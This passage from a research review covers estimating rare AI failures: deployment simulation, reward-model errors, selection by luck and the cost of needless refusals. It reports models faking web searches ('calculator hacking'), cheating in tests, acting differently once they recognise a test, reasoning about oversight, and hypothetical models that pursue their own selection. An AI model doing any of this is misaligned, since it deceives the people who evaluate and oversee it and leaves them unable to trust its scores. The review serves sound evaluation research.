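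The main experiments can't isolate the value of predictability, because the training also made the models safer. In the password game, both this training and direct training against the risk lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. When a leak is that unlikely, a forecast error of one or two orders of magnitude makes no practical difference.

A gentler version of the method, which keeps the model close to its starting point, comes closer to isolating predictability. It reduced the squared error of forecasts by a factor of 4.4 in a harder password game and by 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts, where forecasts improved for 33 of 40 held-out sets. An earlier attempt on those prompts with the stronger version ruined the models, and most of their replies consisted of asterisks. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore don't count the improved forecasts from that attempt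 as evidence.

A model could also learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer. In the password game, the score covered only the first token of the reply, so the model might have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this in a 4-billion-parameter model, using 8,064 longer replies from each version. The original model leaked the password in 388 of its replies and the trained model in none.

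The training needs sets of prompts as large as those seen in deployment, and the sets must already include the rare kind of prompt. In both main tests, the training data included the rare attacks and trap-filled layouts, and the held-out prompts and layouts were of the same kinds. It is unknown whether a model trained this way would fail predictably on an attack that nobody had collected.

### Replaying conversations with an unreleased model

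A developer with many users already has a large sample of ordinary inputs. OpenAI uses its own in a method called deployment simulation, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026):

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
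2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have another model grade every reply for each known kind. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast of how often it will occur after release.
5. After release, grade a sample of real conversations in the same way and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with account details and identifying information removed. It covered four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as hateful content, invented facts and lying about tool use. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before the release, then improved the simulator and registered new ones before looking at the production results. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

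Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation with a set of challenging prompts, which were real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. These prompts covered nine categories of disallowed content. Over three releases, the actual rate in a category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%).

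Three of the six misses for the challenging prompts concerned extremist content. No model had failed on any of those prompts, so they gave no predicted direction, but the actual rate changed each time. Deployment simulation missed once. It predicted that sexual content would become less common in GPT-5.2, but the rate rose from 53 to 89 cases per 100,000 replies.

Across all 20 categories and three releases, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some categories are more than 100 times as common as others and usually stay that way. For GPT-5.4, based on the published rates, the simulation's forecasts had a correlation of about 0.88 with the actual rates, and reusing the rates of its predecessor, GPT-5.2, gave 0.87.

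The simulation also failed to beat the assumption of no change on the team's preregistered measure, which scores a forecast by the probability it gave to the number of cases that later occurred. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). For invented facts, it forecast 127 cases per 100,000, which was further from the actual rate of 322 than the previous rate of 268 was. For lying about tools, it forecast 198, which was much closer to the actual rate of 207 than the previous rate of 65 was.

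Williams and colleagues point out that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favours the assumption of no change. The simulation was closer than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Large changes matter most for a release decision, but a developer can't know beforehand which categories will have them.

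The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Most of this error seems to have come from differences between the simulator and the real product. Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer conversation openings from its own deployment, so that changes in what users ask could not add to the error. They concluded that with a perfectly realistic simulator, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

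Realistic tools are hardest to provide for agents, which may read files, run programs and contact other services hundreds of times in one task. Connecting an untested model to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead had another language model imitate the tools' responses, using 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. At first, a model comparing simulated sessions with real ones mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. Once the imitating model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only connections, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

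Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use public ones instead. Forecasts based on 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations.

### Failures too rare for the sample

A random sample of conversations contains each scenario at roughly its natural frequency, so the developer doesn't have to list the scenarios, estimate how common they are or correct for oversampling. Real conversations also look less like tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of them as evaluations, compared with 5.1% of simulated conversations and nearly all of the traditional tests.

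Rare failures stay rare in a sample that keeps natural frequencies, which limits what the method can measure. OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), says that in these experiments the method isn't expected to measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. That limit fits the sample size of about 200,000 conversations from each of the three earlier models. The next table shows what a sample of that size can measure.

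| True rate | Expected cases in 200,000 replies | Typical relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 400 | 500 | 4% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 10 | 32% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.02 | Usually no cases at all |

Invented facts and false claims of finished work are near the top of this range, and extremist content is near the bottom. The forecast for extremist content from GPT-5.4 was 1.3 per 100,000, or two or three replies in a sample of this size. The actual rate was 4.6 per 100,000.

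Finding an unknown kind of misbehaviour takes more cases than measuring a known one. In their audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, Williams and colleagues found no new kinds. They assumed that they would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times, which gave a detection threshold of roughly 1 in 35,000. A fault at that rate would appear 20 times on average, with only about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times.

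The evidence that such an audit works comes from one example. The researchers audited a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1 after the fact and found that the audit would have revealed calculator hacking, which first appeared with that model. But calculator hacking was fairly common, so detecting it is weak evidence that the audit would reveal a much rarer fault.

A sample of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million, so OpenAI treats deployment simulation as a supplement to adversarial testing and targeted analysis of rare risks.

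Doubling the number of conversations would halve the limit but also double the cost. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for the oversampling, as in importance sampling. A developer could also score simulated replies by how close they came to a failure and extend a line through the highest scores, as Jones and colleagues do. Neither approach would reveal a failure that depends on a new tool or kind of use, because the old conversations contain no examples of it.

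## When weighting, searching and selecting mislead

A developer can apply any of these methods correctly and still end up with a dangerous system. The grader may be wrong in the scenario that gets extra weight, or the winning candidate may have won by luck. The system may have learned to recognise the test. Even if none of this happens, the caution that the system learned for rare dangers may make it worse at ordinary work.

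### Graders that are wrong where the weight goes

Developers usually check a learned reward model by its average error on a sample of ordinary cases. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores every answer correctly except one harmful kind, which deserves 0 but gets 10. If 1 in 10,000 answers in the sample is of this kind, the average error is only 0.001. A policy trained to maximise the score will still learn to give the harmful answer every time, and its true reward will be 0. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) shows that low average error in a learned reward does not guarantee low regret.

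In ordinary training, rarity gives some protection against such mistakes. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, compared training on the true reward with training on a reward that is wrong only for certain improbable answers. In their simplified model with a single prompt, the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of answers differ by at most ε up to time T, provided that the starting policy gives the wrongly scored answers a total probability of at most

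2ε / (Δ × e^(10 × B² × T))

Here Δ is the largest scoring error, B is the largest size of the feature vectors that describe the answers, and T is roughly the learning rate times the number of updates. With B = 1, each extra unit of T makes the permitted probability about 22,000 times smaller, so the guarantee covers only short training runs or extremely improbable answers.

Rare prompts are similarly protected from the grader's mistakes because training hardly ever uses them, but oversampling and searching remove that protection. In the earlier model of fading signals, running a scenario in half of all episodes instead of 1 in 10,000 made the policy learn 5,000 times as fast. If the grader scores the wrong action higher in that scenario, the policy will learn the wrong action faster by the same factor. RePULSe has the same weakness, because its second model searches for improbable answers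 with terrible scores and would also find harmless answers that the grader wrongly scored that way.

A reward model's accuracy only roughly predicts how well a policy trained on it will perform. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) made ten reward models from the same language model by flipping a different share of the labels in each one's training data. They treated each in turn as the true reward and trained policies on the other nine. With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the policy's true performance, and reward models of similar accuracy sometimes produced policies that performed quite differently. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a more accurate reward model can train a policy much more slowly than a less accurate one if it gives nearly equal scores to the policy's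 initial answers.

Performance on safety prompts correlated more strongly with the grader's accuracy on those prompts (0.53) than with its accuracy on mathematics prompts (0.33). A developer who adds weight to a rare scenario should therefore check the grader on cases from that scenario, which a random sample will usually miss. Wen and colleagues also found that, for the same annotation budget, the check is more informative if people grade more answers to each prompt.

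### Extreme errors and the penalty for drifting

Developers often limit the damage from a faulty reward model by penalising the policy for departing from the original model. The usual penalty is based on KL divergence, which measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa and colleagues, 2024) shows that this penalty can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size.

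Suppose the chance of an error greater than t is 1/t³. The policy now changes a share 1/t of its answers to ones with an error greater than t. Its average score goes up by about 1 or more, and the KL divergence is roughly

(1/t) × ln(t²)

The divergence is 0.014 when t = 1,000 and 0.00003 when t = 1 million. The policy therefore gets the extra score with almost no penalty and no gain in true reward. If the chance of an error greater than t were e⁻ᵗ, the divergence would stay close to 1 and the penalty would remain effective.

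With t = 1 million, the policy would answer normally in all but one in a million cases, so ordinary tests would probably miss the change. Training on the worst outcomes wouldn't help either, because the overrated answers have the highest scores.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models by sampling many texts and by searching for texts with extreme scores. The results mostly suggested light tails. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, loosening the penalty allows true reward to rise without limit. But the researchers doubt the errors are independent, because other experiments found that optimising a reward model too hard eventually lowers true quality.

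Capping high scores is enough to prevent the heavy-tailed failure. The developer can leave the penalty for a disaster as large as before. Capping that penalty too would bring back the earlier problem of scores that understate the harm.

Another remedy sets the penalty according to how far the developer trusts the grader. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) assumes that the grader's scores have a correlation of r with true reward under the original policy. As *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) explains, the strength of the penalty is then

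λ = σ × √(1 − r²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. With σ = 1, λ is 0.44 for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.87 for a correlation of 0.5. The penalty applies to changes in how often the policy visits each situation and takes each action there, and it guarantees a minimum improvement in average true reward. However, r is an average over the original policy's behaviour, so it can be high even if the grader is wrong throughout a rare scenario.

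Developers can also update the grader as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) repeatedly retrains the reward model on its original data, using importance weights to emphasise the answers that the current policy is likely to give. This significantly improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. This method still can't correct the grader on kinds of answers missing from the original data.

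### Wrong labels in the worst group

Methods that give more weight to cases with a high loss may confuse mislabelled cases with difficult ones. Suppose that 20% of the labels in one group are wrong at random. If the model can't memorise individual examples, its average loss on that group can't go below

−0.2 × ln 0.2 − 0.8 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.50

Suppose the model's loss on a correctly labelled, dangerous group is 0.30. With η = 0.1, group DRO multiplies the ratio of the noisy group's weight to the dangerous group's by e^0.02 each time it draws one example from each. After 200 such pairs, this ratio is about 55 times its starting value. It keeps growing until the model does as badly on the dangerous group as on the noisy one.

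*Focus on the Common Good* (2021) observed this in a small experiment with three groups. When 20% of the labels in one group were flipped, group DRO ended up training on that group alone. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage on the bird and celebrity pictures from the earlier tests of group DRO. The table shows worst-group accuracy for group DRO and for POTER, the paper's own method.

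| Labels flipped | Waterbirds, group DRO | Waterbirds, POTER | CelebA, group DRO | CelebA, POTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 90.9% | 89.3% | 90.4% |
| 10% | 72.9% | 89.4% | 66.9% | 87.6% |
| 20% | 54.3% | 87.9% | 59.5% | 82.8% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 85.3% | 54.8% | 78.2% |

POTER gives more weight to training pictures that resemble a small reference set of correctly labelled pictures, mostly or entirely from the rare groups. It doesn't use the loss to set weights. A land bird mislabelled as a waterbird looks unlike the reference waterbirds, so it gets little weight. The method depends on a representative reference set, and Jo and colleagues leave open what to do when a group is missing from it.

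*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also uses a small, clean set to choose the weights. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the labels in the remaining data were wrong. The paper recommends spending a limited labelling budget on the quality of the small set. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) instead gives extra weight only to groups that simple features can identify. Random labelling mistakes have no simple feature in common, so they get no extra weight.

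These experiments concern classifiers, but training on the worst outcomes has the same weakness. Suppose a grader gives the lowest score to 1 harmless episode in 200, while a real disaster occurs once in 10,000 episodes. A batch of 10,000 then contains about 50 false disasters and one real one. That is few enough for people to review by hand, which would also show how often the grader's lowest scores are wrong.

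### Winners by chance

Suppose a developer runs 100 candidates through a dangerous scenario 50 times each, and every candidate fails 5% of the time. Each has a 7.7% chance of passing all 50 trials, so about 8 will have a perfect record. If one more candidate fails only once in 1,000 trials, it will probably have a perfect record too, and the test can't distinguish it from the others. The earlier test of 50 humanoid policies had this problem, because 36 never fell.

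A second test can separate the candidates that have perfect records. If each gets 200 new trials, one that fails 5% of the time has about a 1 in 28,500 chance of passing them all, while the good one has an 82% chance. The new trials should use new scenarios, because repeating the old ones would reduce the influence of chance on the outcomes but still favour a candidate that happens to suit them.

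If there is no second test, the developer can correct for the number of candidates. The 95% upper limit of 3/n after n clean trials holds for a single candidate. For a winner picked from m candidates, the limit is about

(3 + ln m) / n

For 50 trials and 100 candidates, this gives 15% instead of 6%. Lowering the limit to 6% takes about 127 trials per candidate, or about 280 with a million candidates, so the correction grows slowly with m. But m has to count every version the developer tested, including discarded ones, so readers can't make the correction if the developer reports only the winner.

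Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, looked for the best questions for finding out whether a language model can recognise a test. They considered all 21,699 sets of up to five questions from a list of 20. With so many sets to choose from, the best one probably owed part of its score to luck, so they picked the best set for each model on one part of the data and measured its performance on the rest. The chosen sets still did better on the new data than the average random set, but for one of the four models checked this way, the chosen set did about as well as a fixed set from earlier work.

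Case-by-case selection is especially likely to reward luck if each candidate tries each case only once. Suppose 1,000 candidates each fail a dangerous case 95% of the time. About 50 will pass a single trial, and lexicase selection will treat those 50 as specialists whenever that case comes first. Running the case 20 times per candidate would show that they pass about as rarely as the others.

Luck can also mislead a search for high regret. PAIRED estimates regret by subtracting the protagonist's average reward from the antagonist's best. If a fair coin flip decides whether each attempt earns 1 or 0, the antagonist's best of three attempts averages 0.875 and the protagonist's average is 0.5, so the estimated regret is 0.375 even though there is nothing to learn. Using the antagonist's average instead would remove this bias, but it would also lower the estimate when the antagonist has found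 a good solution that it can't yet repeat.

### Tests that a model recognises

A system may also do well in the listed scenarios because it has learned those particular ones. Testing it on new scenarios would reveal this, unless the system recognises that they too are part of a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

Li and colleagues showed 12 language models 746 transcripts from evaluations and real use, and asked which were evaluations. They measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, counting ties as half. The models scored between 76% and 89%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest. Because the researchers asked directly, the scores measure how well a model can recognise tests, but not how often it thinks about them without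 being asked.

In OpenAI's study of simulated deployment, Williams and colleagues also counted how often GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that its alignment was being tested, and how often it engaged in "metagaming", their term for reasoning about the oversight process.

| Conversations | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 0.007% | 0.076% |
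| Tests for scheming | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 1.2% | 76.0% |

Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company's auditors examined the internal activations of Claude Mythos 5.2 and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models have nearly caught up with American ones in a few months. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment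 because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

Recognising a test matters if it changes what the model does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) ran two Anthropic models in an environment that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line telling the model it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the comparison very tentative because the work took a couple of days and covered one environment.

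An effect of this size could make selection favour candidates that recognise tests over candidates that cheat less. Suppose two candidates both cheat 34% of the time when they don't recognise a test and 7% of the time when they do. If the first recognises half of the tests and the second recognises 90%, their measured rates are 20.5% and 9.7%. The developer picks the second, although both would cheat at the same rate in any use they don't mistake for a test.

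In other cases, models have behaved worse during tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI checked whether six models respected warnings. All six did worse in the test than in roughly comparable real coding sessions, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material.

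Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested have had mixed results. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made it more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work on open models in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on the models' answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between recognising a test and acting differently, though it studied just one model's behaviour in depth.

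A developer therefore can't correct a test score for evaluation awareness by a fixed amount. More realistic tests partly avoid the problem, as the low rates for simulated deployment show. But according to Infobae, OpenAI warns that a new generation of models may detect that an environment is simulated when the previous generation did not, for example because a simulated tool gives inconsistent answers. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of awareness next to each safety result. A developer with access to a model's activations can also suppress the model's awareness of the test and see whether the failure rate changes.

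### Models that aim at being selected

More seriously, training may produce a model whose goal is to score well or to be chosen for deployment. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes several such goals. One model might seek high reward in the current episode, while another might seek influence over how the deployed system behaves, even if that means giving up reward now. The essay contrasts both with a schemer, which seeks deployment as a means to some further goal.

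Training might produce models that want to be selected for its own sake, because that single goal works in every training task. A schemer would also need to work out that being selected serves its further goal. Training never rewards that extra reasoning, so it might fade and leave only the wish to be selected.

Searching for failures and training on them could make the problem harder to see. A model that seeks reward in the current episode might try to take control of its own score if developers gave it an apparently safe chance, and they would probably notice. Training against that behaviour might remove the motive, but it might also produce a model that avoids such traps because it wants to be deployed. The essay suggests keeping some high-quality checks out of training, so that a model can't learn to satisfy them.

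The evidence for these motives is indirect. Redwood Research notes signs of something like reward-seeking in some current models, but calls it far from certain that models with such goals will arise. The high rates of metagaming in OpenAI's tests are consistent with these motives, but a model that has merely learned to look for marking criteria would produce them too. Fable 5.2's behaviour is also ambiguous. It rarely cheated in most environments built as traps, but cheated on an ordinary coding task with exploitable flaws. It might be trying to look good, or have learned to recognise a certain style of test and behave well there.

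### The cost of extra caution

Training with a distorted mix of scenarios can hide how often the system will be needlessly cautious. Suppose a chatbot refuses 95% of dangerous requests and 1% of harmless ones. If half of the training requests are dangerous, about 99% of its refusals in training are correct. But if only 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous in use, 10,000 requests lead to about 100 needless refusals and about one correct one. The refusals are then worthwhile only if answering a dangerous request does more than about 105 times as much harm as refusing a harmless one. Developers therefore need to measure needless refusals on ordinary requests, in the proportions that occur in use, as well as on harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

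Jo and colleagues give recent figures for the loss of average accuracy in classification. Each cell in the table shows average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy. In CivilComments, a model has to classify online comments as toxic or not. The last column shows a method that loses little average accuracy. On Waterbirds this is DFR, which trains a network in the ordinary way and then retrains only its last layer. On the other two tasks it is LEIA, which makes a limited adjustment to a trained network.

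| Task | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Low-cost method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% / 62.6% | 92.7% / 90.6% | 97.0% / 90.2% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.7% | 92.6% / 89.3% | 95.2% / 85.0% |
| CivilComments | 92.1% / 58.6% | 89.9% / 69.0% | 90.9% / 72.9% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 2 to 5 points. On Waterbirds, DFR achieved almost the same worst-group accuracy while lowering average accuracy by only 0.3 points. On CelebA, LEIA did not measurably lower average accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy was lower than group DRO's. The loss in average accuracy therefore seems to depend on the method as well as the goal.

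Few comparable figures exist for large language models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists misuse better than Sonnet 4.6, but gives slightly more replies that are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Many things changed between the two models, so the safety training may not have caused the change in tone. The trade-off was small for Redwood's strict injury filter and for the small language model trained on the worst 10% of its answers, but neither experiment tested a general assistant, where a refusal may leave the user with no alternative.

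### What a developer should report

A reader can check for most of these faults if the developer publishes a few figures for each dangerous scenario. An invented report on an AI agent might contain these:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Scenario | A tool returns another customer's private data; 600 new versions in the final test |
| Scenario frequency | 1 in 10,000 tasks; plausible range 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 5,000 |
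| Conditional failure rate | 3 failures in 600 trials, one per version |
| Grader check | Of 50 failures that people found by hand, the grader caught 40 |
| Candidates | 100 tried; only the winner took the final test |
| Test recognition | The model identified 60% of test episodes as tests, and 5% of real ones |
| Ordinary performance | Needless refusals rose from 0.8% to 1.1% of ordinary tasks |

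The simplest estimate of the overall failure rate from this scenario is 0.0001 × 3/600, or 0.5 per million tasks. A more pessimistic estimate starts from the 95% upper limit for 3 failures in 600 trials, which is about 1.3%. Since the grader misses a fifth of failures, this rises to 1.6%, and at the highest plausible frequency of the scenario the overall rate is about 3 per million. Neither estimate needs correcting for the selection among 100 candidates, because only the winner was run on the final test and all the scenarios in that test were new.

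The model's ability to recognise the test adds further uncertainty. If it fails only when it doesn't recognise a test, all 3 failures came from the 240 test episodes it mistook for real ones. In real use, it recognises 95% of episodes as real, so its conditional failure rate would be more than double the test rate, and the pessimistic figure would rise to nearly 8 per million.
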